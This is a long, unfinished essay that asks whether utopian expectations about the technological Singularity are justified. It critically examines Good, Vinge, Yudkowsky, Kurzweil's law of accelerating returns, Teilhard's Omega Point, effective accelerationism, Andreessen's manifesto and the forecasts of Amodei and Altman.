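# Are Utopian Expectations a Sound Basis for Thinking About the Technological Singularity?

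## What is the Singularity, and when is an expectation about it utopian?

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people drive change too fast or too deep for people to foresee. Most accounts of it involve an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so capability rises ever faster. The loop is supposed to lead to superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

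The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann described ever faster technological progress and an "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge noted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind, and superhuman machines became part of the idea later.

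Whether such a period will come and whether it would be good are separate questions. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, call the first "analytically prior" to the second and complain that public debate keeps leaving it out. The opposite mistake is just as common. People argue at length that the change is coming, then treat that argument as if it also settled how the change will end. The two writers who did most to shape the idea were more careful to separate the two questions.

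### What Good and Vinge said about the outcome

I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. Good (1959) imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that people could set to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over the problems of science, and nobody would need a job. He wrote that this might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled matters, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

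Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) was more optimistic. He expected medicine to make giant strides every month and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. But he also listed new problems, including overpopulation once disease had gone and unemployment once the machines had designed efficient robots. He thought machines could give useful political advice about these problems if they were "properly 'motivated'".

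Good's best-known statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens by asserting that "the survival of man depends on" building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. The paper became famous for arguing that, because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

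A Gizmodo article points out that later writers almost always leave out that proviso. For example, organism.earth's page *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* ends the sentence at "need ever make", which turns a conditional claim into a promise. With the proviso included, Good's argument supports expecting a very capable machine, but nothing in its steps about machines designing machines gives a reason to expect that machine to be docile.

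Vinge's view was gloomier and stranger. He predicted that within thirty years people would be able to create superhuman intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Whichever came first, the new minds would produce still better ones on ever shorter timescales. He called the result "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also thought that if it was possible, nobody could stop it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country banning it would only leave it to others.

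Vinge gave more than one answer to whether the Singularity would be good. He wrote in his abstract that "the human era will be ended", and later that things could get "pretty bad". Physical extinction was one possibility, and perhaps not the most frightening, given how people treat the animals they find useful. Later in the essay he asked what people would request if they could have the Singularity made to order. His list included humans becoming their own successors, kind treatment for those who preferred to stay as they were, and immortality. Even this best case troubled him, because a mind that lived for ever would have to keep growing, and would eventually have little fellow-feeling with the person it had once been. He ended by calling the new era "simply too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil".

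In his essay, Vinge first uses the phrase "golden age" to describe what people might enjoy if the Singularity never came: excellent hardware, no runaway intelligence, and an end to progress.

### Three schools, and what they leave out

By 2007 the word "Singularity" covered several different ideas, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools. He gave each a moderate "core" claim and a bolder "strong" one.

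The first school is accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It mainly claims that people expect about as much change as they have already lived through, but technological change speeds up because new technology helps produce more technology. The strong version adds that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

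Yudkowsky called the second school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, and credited it to Vinge. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human brains, which have produced all progress so far, and that the future that follows will be stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that a person would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable.

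The intelligence explosion school, that of Good and Yudkowsky, starts from the observation that intelligence is the source of technology. If technology can in turn raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each triggered only 0.9 others on average, the process would die out after about ten improvements in total, whereas at 1.1 it would keep growing until it reached some physical limit.

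The three core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observed, but their strong versions contradict one another. Someone who describes the year 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the event horizon claim, which rules out such descriptions. They also contradict the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress would depart from the old trend once faster minds were doing the research.

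None of the core claims implies that the result will be good or bad. Accelerating change is a claim about speed, and faster invention brings weapons sooner as well as vaccines. The event horizon is a claim about how strange the future will be. The intelligence explosion is a claim about ability, and a reader could accept it fully while expecting either of Good's two endings. To conclude from any of these claims that the world will be good, a believer has to add premises about who or what controls the new capability, what they want from it, and whether people would be glad of the outcome.

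If superintelligence is an event horizon beyond which the future is unforeseeable, then nobody can foresee that it will bring paradise or ruin. Yet people who call that future unforeseeable often predict one or the other. In an interview released on 6 December 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and that it was "hard to have a strong intuition" about what models much smarter than people could do. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he also predicted that people looking back in twenty or thirty years "will not believe how bad we have it".

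This need not be a flat contradiction. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To know where it would move, one would have to play at its level. But a spectator who cannot predict the next move can still sensibly bet that Deep Blue will win, because IBM's engineers built it to win and the rules of chess define winning. So one can predict an outcome without knowing the steps if one knows the system's goal. A superintelligence's goal is in dispute, and Good made his whole forecast depend on it. Moderate ignorance about the future still allows a reasoned hope, while the strong event horizon rules out both hope and dread, at least as forecasts.

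### Optimistic, utopian, teleological

Thomas More invented the word "utopia" for a book he published in 1516. He joined the Greek words for "no" and "place". The encyclopedia entry *Utopias and Utopianism* explains that he was also playing on the similar-sounding "eutopia", a good place. A dystopia is the opposite, an imagined society where people live in misery and fear.

Lyman Tower Sargent's standard definition of a utopia, quoted in Perlego's *Utopia vs. Dystopia* (2023), is a non-existent society, described in some detail, that the writer meant readers of the time to see as "considerably better" than their own. This works well for novels, but applied to AI it would include almost anyone who expects cheaper medicine. It is more useful to define a utopian expectation as the belief that the Singularity will, or probably will, produce an ideal or nearly ideal world. An example is the belief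 that after the Singularity there will be no disease, no poverty and no work that anybody minds doing.

A merely optimistic expectation is much weaker than a utopian one. An optimist might expect, for example, that AI will probably leave most people healthier and richer than they are now, if governments manage it sensibly. Philosophers disagree about how much even an optimist has to believe. Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, ties optimism to the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. Königs rejects this account and distinguishes it from a weaker one, on which technology makes the world better. A world can improve every year and still be, on balance, a bad place to live, so showing that AI will improve the world does not show that the world will be good, let alone ideal.

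Teleology is the view that history or evolution moves toward an end that explains its course. Aristotle's example from nature was the acorn, whose end is to become an oak. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of History and Historiography* gives Hegel as the canonical case of a teleological view of history. A teleological expectation about AI might be that intelligence has been rising since life began and that the Singularity is what it has been rising toward. Someone could hold this view without expecting people to enjoy the result. Nor does a utopian have to believe that history has a direction, since a very good world might come about through luck and hard work.

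Fisher and Severini use "teleological" more broadly, for any position on which the technological transformation of humanity is inevitable, and they apply it to both Vinge and Kurzweil. That seems too hasty in Vinge's case. He thought competition between governments and firms made the Singularity unavoidable. Competition is an ordinary cause, and its outcome can be unavoidable without being a purpose, like the path of an avalanche once it has started. Kurzweil is a much clearer example. Fisher and Severini show that he has described the spread of order as the "purpose" of technological change and the Singularity as humanity's "destiny".

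### Forecast, destination and aim

The same picture of a good future can do quite different jobs, and the evidence that bears on it depends on the job.

Someone who offers a utopia as a forecast is claiming that it will probably arrive. Readers can test this like any other claim about probability, by checking each step of the reasoning, considering what else might happen and looking at how similar forecasts turned out.

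A utopia can also be seen as the destination of history. This view needs more defense, because a believer needs reasons to think that history has a direction and that it leads to something good. It is also harder to refute, because a believer can explain every setback as a delay. The view can be dangerous in practice as well. In the essay *In defense of utopia*, Sargent warns that people who are sure they have the truth, and who have the power and the will to impose it, "create dystopia in the name of utopia". He still defends utopias, and thinks a failed one should be replaced with a better one.

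Finally, a utopia can be an aim. A medical researcher can reasonably spend her career on a disease she thinks she has a one in ten chance of curing, as long as a cure would be worth having and the attempt does not sacrifice more than it could gain. Poor odds alone do not make an aim unreasonable, though they may affect how much one should risk for it. Vinge's wish list belongs in this category, because he was asking what people should want from the Singularity, having warned a few pages earlier that it might kill them.

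Evidence against one of these uses need not count against the others. A poor record of prediction weakens a utopian expectation as a forecast but may not weaken it as an aim. However, a future can be desirable without being likely, so praising it does not answer doubts about whether it will happen.

This applies to bad endings too. Sargent (2022), in *Rethinking utopia and utopianism*, counts both "dreams and nightmares" about how people live as utopianism. A confident expectation of doom can have the same form as an expectation of paradise, in which one event ends the present order, everybody meets the same fate, and the person predicting it claims to know what that fate is. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who find in utopian and dystopian visions of AI "a common tendency to treat it akin to a separate species". But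 a warning is not automatically a dystopian prophecy. Good allowed for extermination and Vinge for extinction, and neither claimed to know that it would happen. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in twenty has a reason to take precautions, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire. A warning takes on the utopian form when the person giving it moves from saying that catastrophe might happen to saying that it will, without any new evidence.

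By December 2026, people had to make decisions based on such expectations. In November, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, had reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027, and Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, argued that the Singularity had already begun. Altman himself told his interviewers that limits would be needed on how fast and how far AI systems improve themselves, which makes little sense to anyone who assumes the outcome will be good.

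## Why have people expected the Singularity to end well?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose name Yudkowsky attached to the school of accelerating change, makes the fullest case for a good ending. He argues that intelligence has been growing since long before there were people, that its growth follows a law, and that the Singularity is the next stage. Other writers have made similar arguments from theology, thermodynamics and economics. Most of them treat a good future as where history was already heading.

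### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) calls the common assumption that change will continue at its recent pace the "intuitive linear" view. He thinks the pace has been rising since life began, because each stage of evolution produces methods that are used to create the next. The earliest steps of life took billions of years, new body plans in the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. He sees technology as a faster continuation of biological evolution, since engineers use each computer to design the next.

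He turned this feedback into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = C₁W

He also assumes that people add to knowledge at a rate proportional to the computing power they have:

dW/dt = C₂V

Combining the two gives dW/dt = C₁C₂W. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to its size, like money at compound interest, and computing power grows exponentially along with it.

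Kurzweil thought the real growth was faster still, because people spend more on a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. So he added a term N for spending on computing, which itself grows exponentially, and made the growth of knowledge proportional to N × V. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose rate of exponential growth is also growing exponentially. (The formula printed in the essay is slower than that, because its exponent rises only with the square of time. His assumptions do lead to a double exponential if one solves them.)

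As evidence, he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He estimated that this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing.

Kurzweil's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that computing power (V) is proportional to knowledge (W). He calls this conservative, since separate innovations tend to multiply one another's effects. But if the easy improvements come first, and computing power rises only with the square root of knowledge, V would rise in a straight line even though knowledge and computers were still improving each other. That is the pattern Kurzweil accuses other people of assuming. A feedback loop therefore produces acceleration only if it is strong enough, as Yudkowsky's comparison with a chain reaction also showed, and only measurement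 can settle how strong it is.

### Six epochs and two dates

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) fits the law into a history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs by where information is stored. In the first four, it is stored in atoms, then DNA, then brains, then the designs of hardware and software. The Singularity begins in the fifth, when human intelligence merges with technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy for computation, until "the universe wakes up". He calls this "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe".

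The numbering makes the scheme more persuasive than it should be, because it presents two predictions as if they had the same standing as the four epochs that have already happened.

Kurzweil gives two dates for the fifth epoch. He has long predicted that AI will match people at every task by 2029. By 2045, he expects people to have merged with AI and multiplied their own intelligence. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of Southern California website, quotes him as expecting a billionfold increase and adds that he takes the law to prove the Singularity inevitable. The publisher's summary of his sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), predicts a millionfold increase by the same year. That is a thousand times smaller, but the difference does not seem to affect his argument. In a passage from the sequel quoted in *At the Cusp of a New Epoch* (2024), on the American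 Philosophical Association's blog, he expects the merger to work through nanotechnology that extends the brain with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud".

It seems fair to call Kurzweil's expectations utopian, though they are less certain than his critics sometimes suggest. In the opening chapter of his 2005 book, he promises a nearly ideal world in which people live as long as they want, tiny robots reverse aging and clean up pollution, and humanity overcomes its "age-old" problems. But he described the Singularity that year as "neither utopian nor dystopian", and warned that it would also strengthen people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations. Kurzweil (2024) has chapters called "Life is getting exponentially better" and "Peril".

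### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted prediction is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He calculates this by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade.

The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Call the rate in 2000 one year of progress per calendar year. By 2010 it has reached 2, by 2020 it has reached 4, and by 2100 it has reached 1,024. If one counts each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years. Kurzweil seems to count this way, because he also says that a century of progress will take only 25 calendar years, and 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 is exactly 100. If the first decade runs at the old rate instead, the total is half as large. Here is how the figure changes with the assumptions:

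| Assumed rate of progress | Years of progress, 2000 to 2100 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every decade, each decade counted at its closing rate | 20,460 |
| Doubles every decade, with smooth growth in between | about 14,760 |
| Doubles every decade, each decade counted at its opening rate | 10,230 |
| Doubles every decade until 2050, then stays level (closing rates) | 2,220 |
| Doubles every two decades (closing rates) | 1,240 |
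| Never changes | 100 |

The choice between opening and closing rates hardly matters, because even 10,000 years of progress in a century would be astonishing. The doubling time matters a great deal. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the total falls by about 95%. Half of the 20,460 years fall in the 2090s, so the figure depends most on the decade people in 2001 knew least about.

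The meaning of a "year of progress" is also unclear. For computers, one can measure speed per dollar. For progress in general, Kurzweil uses the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, which he estimates from the gaps between major events such as the first cells, the wheel and the personal computer. Somebody has to decide which events are major, but Kurzweil replies that the pattern does not depend on his choices, because fifteen lists, including ones from Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, show the same acceleration.

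This reply is reasonable, but it does not fully remove the problem. All fifteen lists come from modern authors, who know recent inventions in much finer detail than ancient ones. The method itself also produces part of the slope. On a list that stops at the present, the gap between an event and the next one cannot be longer than the time from that event until now, so events of the last fifty years must have short gaps after them, whether or not anything has sped up.

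The figure's meaning also changes easily. According to the summary of *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a public talk, the next 90 years will bring as much change as the last 10,000. But 10,000 years of change at the year-2000 rate is far more than the last 10,000 years contained, because on Kurzweil's account change was slow for nearly all of them. He counted the whole twentieth century as only about twenty years of change at the year-2000 rate.

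### The Omega Point

The idea that evolution is heading toward a higher intelligence is older than the computer industry. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and paleontologist, wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* in the 1930s. The Catholic Church forbade him to publish it, and it came out in 1955, after his death. Teilhard saw evolution as a movement toward greater complexity and, with it, greater consciousness. Matter had produced life, and life had produced thought, which now surrounded the Earth in a layer he called the noosphere. He expected this layer to draw together as people communicated more closely, until it reached a final unity, the Omega Point.

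Steinhart (2008), in *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*, argues that Teilhard was almost certainly the first to discuss technological progress accelerating to a Singularity in which human intelligence becomes superintelligence. Cabinet magazine (2017) finds an "almost exact overlap" between Teilhard's vision of the future and Kurzweil's. The theologian Ilia Delio objects to the comparison in a passage on the P2P Foundation's *Ultrahumanism* page, where she argues that Teilhard wanted to deepen "the whole biological process of life" rather than use technology to escape the limits of biology.

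Whichever reading is right, Teilhard had something that his secular successors lack, which was a reason for expecting the end to be good. He believed that the Omega Point already existed, that it was personal, and that it was the God of Christianity, drawing the world toward himself. He also insisted that individuals would not dissolve into it. "The Future-Universal could not be anything else but the Hyper-Personal", he wrote, in a line that the Dialogue Institute's *Teilhard* quotes. A reader who shares his faith has grounds to trust the destination. A reader who keeps the upward path but drops the God at the end of it needs some other grounds. (Whether Kurzweil has in effect kept the religion as well is a separate dispute.)

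### Effective accelerationism

Some people have looked to physics for grounds to expect a good outcome. In May 2022, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced a movement named effective accelerationism, or e/acc (*Tech Strikes Back*, The New Atlantis). Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out its reasoning.

They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on dissipative adaptation, the tendency of matter in a flow of energy to arrange itself in ways that absorb and use that energy. They infer that futures are far more likely if matter in them captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, life does this well, and intelligence helps life do it better. They see capitalism as another form of intelligence because competition moves resources to the organizations that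 use them best. They say this process leads toward a limit, the "technocapital singularity", and that people should have "faith" in the process, speed it up, and follow the "will of the universe".

Beff Jezos and bayeslord also think nobody needs to worry that the future will belong to highly capable machines with no inner experience, because conscious intelligence will have an evolutionary advantage over such "zombie" intelligence. They give no evidence for this beyond their general thermodynamic principle, and it would be surprising if thermodynamics could show it.

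*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is less cosmic and much better known. Marc Andreessen is a venture capitalist who co-founded the browser company Netscape. He believes that technology and markets form an upward spiral in which new technology lowers prices, lower prices free up spending, and the new demand pays for more technology. Intelligence and energy feed the spiral, and he wants to drive both "to infinity". He foresees prices falling until physical goods are as cheap as pencils, and a human population of 50 billion or more.

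Andreessen then writes, "we are not Utopians", meaning that he takes people as they are and expects change to come at the margin. Meyer (2023) disagrees in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen headed the passage "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", and his expectation still counts as utopian because the term includes a *nearly* ideal world.

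Andreessen also says that he favors accelerating technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns". But a law of nature, such as gravity, holds without anyone's help. If the acceleration would fail without the help of investors and governments, then it depends on what they decide. Kurzweil's own model includes such decisions, because N is money that people choose to spend.

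### Do exponential curves last?

The usual objection to Kurzweil is that exponential growth does not last. He himself gives the standard example of rabbits arriving in Australia, which multiply for a time and then reach the limits of food and space. Such growth follows an S-curve, which is slow at first, then steep, then flat.

Kurzweil accepts that any single technology reaches a limit. In 2001 he predicted that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, would end by 2019. But he argues that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over, so that a series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. Computing had moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, then vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. He thinks evolutionary processes do not run short of resources the way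 the rabbits do, because they draw on their own growing stock of tools and on the variety of the world around them. Matter and energy do limit computation, but he calculates that this limit will not be significant in this century.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the end of Moore's law must mean the end of progress in computing, but it does not show that a successor will always appear. Four handovers in a century are a short record, and the field was chosen because they happened there. Other fields have had no such succession. Jet airliners, for example, fly at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s, although Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that his law "applies to all of technology". He could narrow the law to information technology, where his evidence is best, but it would then no longer cover everything his good future depends on, such as cheap manufacturing of almost any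 object, which he expected in the 2020s.

The objection doesn't rule out a Singularity, because even if progress in AI follows an S-curve, the curve might flatten only after machines have far surpassed people. A critic would also have to show that it flattens before then.

### Popper on trends and laws

The philosopher Karl Popper raised a deeper difficulty decades before Kurzweil wrote. He argued against historicism, the belief that history must develop toward a definite end, and his main example was Marxism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out two of his arguments that bear on the law of accelerating returns.

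Popper thought that historicists had confused trends with laws, and he gave technical progress as an example of a trend that had misled them. A law holds everywhere, whenever its conditions are met, while a trend describes what has happened in one place over one period and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, Popper calls the evolution of life on Earth "a unique historical process". It has happened only once, so nobody can check a supposed law of evolution against other cases.

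People do predict eclipses centuries ahead, but Popper pointed out that this works because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these things. Scientific predictions usually take the form "if this happens, then that will." Restated this way, Kurzweil's law is that if spending on computing keeps rising, and if engineers keep finding successors to exhausted technologies, then computing will keep getting cheaper. This claim is sensible and may well be true, but it no longer makes anything inevitable, and each "if" needs its own evidence.

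Popper's other argument is that nobody can predict the future course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know. Anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.

Kurzweil has a partial answer. He can forecast how fast computing will get cheaper without knowing what the next discovery will be, just as an insurer can estimate next year's deaths without knowing who will die. He remarks that the totals in his curves are smooth even though the individual efforts behind them are chaotic. This seems right, and it is compatible with Popper, who ruled out scientific prophecy but not rough probabilities or the practical use of trends.

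However, the answer only works for forecasts of totals, and a good ending depends on particulars. Kurzweil predicts that medical robots will travel through people's capillaries and reverse aging, and that brains will connect to computers in a way people want. Each of these needs specific discoveries that nobody had made when he predicted them. A smooth curve of computing power does not show whether anyone will make those discoveries, or whether someone will find a new weapon first.

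### Where "more" becomes "better"

Even if all these objections fail and the curve continues, the argument still has a gap. The quantities in Kurzweil's model are computing power, knowledge, spending and time, and none of them measures how well anyone lives.

Kurzweil's broader notion of "order" does not show that the Singularity will be good for people. He defines order as how well information fits a purpose, and the purpose in evolution is survival. By that standard, a bacterium that becomes resistant to antibiotics has gained order, which is good for the bacterium but not for the person it infects. Kurzweil's own parable about exponential growth illustrates how growth can do harm. The owner of a lake sees that lily pads cover less than 1 percent of it and goes on vacation. When he comes back a few weeks later, the pads have covered the whole lake and all his fish are dead.

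Kurzweil expects greater intelligence to make the world better because people will merge with it. "Our civilization will remain human", he writes, and he argues that people will share in the new intelligence's gains because they will be part of it. This is a reason for optimism, but it depends on three conditions that the growth curve does not establish. The merger has to happen before independent machines become powerful enough not to need it, people have to be able to afford it, and the merged beings have to keep caring about what people care about now, which Vinge doubted even in his best case.

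Kurzweil also considers people who would rather not merge. He writes that the superhuman intelligences will appear to these people to be "devoted servants", although looking after them will take only a trivial part of the intelligences' powers. In a dialogue at the end of the chapter, the character called Ray says that he "would expect" the new intelligence to respect its biological heritage. Ray is guessing about its motives, and he only expects what Good openly made a condition, that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile.

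The e/acc argument makes the jump more abruptly. Even if the universe favors civilizations that use more energy, it does not follow that people should help them use more. Philosophers call inferring what is good from what is natural the naturalistic fallacy. A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that supporters tend to answer that fighting the universe is pointless because one would lose. But a process can be irresistible and still be bad. A reader of the original *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. Nor do Beff Jezos and bayeslord promise that humans will benefit. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a future without people could count as a success.

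Andreessen states this step as a creed, "We believe growth is progress", but he also supports it with familiar examples. The Green Revolution fed people who were starving, and people invented electric light when they were in the dark and vaccines when they faced pandemics. His argument rests on the observation that technology has often solved serious problems, not on destiny or a law of evolution. He is right about those cases. But each invention helped people only once somebody had grown the crop, wired the house or delivered the vaccine, so how much superintelligence would help depends on whether those later steps would speed up as well.

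## Do gains in AI capability turn into better lives?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tried to estimate how much those later steps would speed up. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the University of Southern California essay of the same name) describes what could happen "if everything goes right". He considers how much difference a very large supply of intelligence would make to each of medicine, mental health, poverty, politics and work, without appealing to any law of evolution or history.

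### A country of geniuses

Amodei uses "powerful AI" to mean a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do anything a person can do through a computer and work alone for days or weeks. Its developer could run millions of copies, each working roughly 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

He doubts that such a system would transform the world within days, which is what he takes "the Singularity" to mean, but he also doubts that it would add very little. Drawing on economics, he argues that extra intelligence helps only until something else runs short, just as hiring another pilot does little for an air force that has run out of planes.

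Amodei lists five things that could hold intelligence back. The outside world limits the pace of research, since greater intelligence does not make cells grow faster and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, which has too few measurements to choose between its many theories. Some systems are chaotic, so even a superb forecaster can predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and the laws of physics cannot be broken. He expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits in time, for instance by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. He adds that an AI would respect the human limits only if it had suitable aims, so his estimates assume the docility that I. J. Good made a condition.

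His boldest estimate is that powerful AI could speed up major discoveries in biology at least tenfold, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He imagines AI as a virtual biologist that plans experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants and invents new methods. He thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier, and most do not depend on one another, so scientists could pursue many at once. He is very skeptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments have to follow others.

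CRISPR supports this argument less well than it seems. Amodei writes that biologists had known of it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see its use. But in 1987 they had found only a puzzling set of repeats in bacterial DNA. They recognized it as an immune defense in the mid-2000s, once they could compare the DNA between the repeats with growing databases of virus genomes. Part of the delay came from missing data, which is one of the limits Amodei himself lists. CRISPR is also an example chosen in hindsight, which leaves out the neglected ideas that didn't work. Amodei has worked in biology, so his tenfold figure is an informed guess, but he himself calls it a guess.

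Amodei expects that, if the guess is right, people will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and live to about 150. He calls the longer lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century. He acknowledges, though, that this increase came mostly from fewer children dying, and slowing aging is a different problem. Popper's warning about trends applies here, even though Amodei doesn't claim the trend is a law.

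He is less sure that everyone will share in the gains. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, $2,000 a head becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so catching up would take the full ten years. He calls this scenario a goal and says it will not happen by default, so it is less of a forecast than his claims about biology. He sees "no strong reason" to think that AI favors peace and democracy, because it can help either side in a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier.

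### When the ten years begin

Amodei counts his 5 to 10 years from the arrival of powerful AI, which he thought in 2024 could come as early as 2026. In June 2026, he still put it a year or two away if existing trends continued (Amodei, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*). On that estimate, the 5 to 10 years would end between 2032 and 2038, so cancer deaths in 2026 do not count against his forecast. People may struggle to agree on when the period starts, however, because AI systems already meet parts of his definition, such as proving unsolved theorems, but fall short on others.

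The June essay also says that a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European regulatory process, which makes the original forecast harder to meet. Amodei warns that without reform, a flood of new candidates would "jam or overload" the process. Suppose AI speeds up discovery tenfold from the first day, and each new drug then needs seven and a half years of trials and review. After five years, patients would have none of the new drugs. After ten years, they would have those discovered in the first two and a half years, which is 25 years' worth at the old rate. If trials and review took only one year, as Amodei supposed in 2024 for drugs that work very well, patients would have 90 years' worth after ten years.

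The AI is equally capable in a compressed century and a compressed quarter of a century, but people test and approve drugs faster in the first. Amodei's partial answer to slow testing and approval is that drugs with large effects need smaller trials and can get faster approval. He also wants regulators to prepare now to accept computer simulations in place of some experiments.

In his 2026 essays, Amodei worries more about who will benefit. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, describes his earlier essay as the dream of a civilization that had come safely through its dangers, and turns to the dangers themselves. He repeated that economic growth of 10 to 20% a year might be possible, but called this a "double-edged sword". He had warned in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, and he also feared that immense wealth would collect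 in a few hands. By June he thought the hard part might now be "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits" rather than producing growth. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a framework for economic policy, takes the same view and says that nobody can confidently predict how quickly AI will spread. Amodei still thinks people have good odds of overcoming the risks if they act decisively.

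### The gentle Singularity

Sam Altman makes a shorter and more confident case in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expects the change to feel gradual to the people living through it, writing that "the singularity happens bit by bit" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). He argues that intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress and that both will become abundant in the 2030s. With both, and good governance, he thinks people could in theory have anything else.

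Good governance, which Altman mentions in parentheses, covers many questions, including who owns the machines, who pays for the medicine and what happens to people whose work is no longer needed.

Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) takes Altman's thesis to be that AI is "all upside". This is a little unfair, because he expects whole classes of jobs to disappear and wants developers to work out how to give AI suitable aims. The blogger thezvi makes a better objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He thinks Altman is trying to persuade readers that everything will be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine". Slow change is a reason for hope because it gives people time to notice and correct mistakes, but it cannot settle that disagreement, because somebody must also have the power and the will to correct them.

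### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish four things that people tend to conflate when discussing AI progress. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models, and innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require firms to reorganize and governments to change laws.

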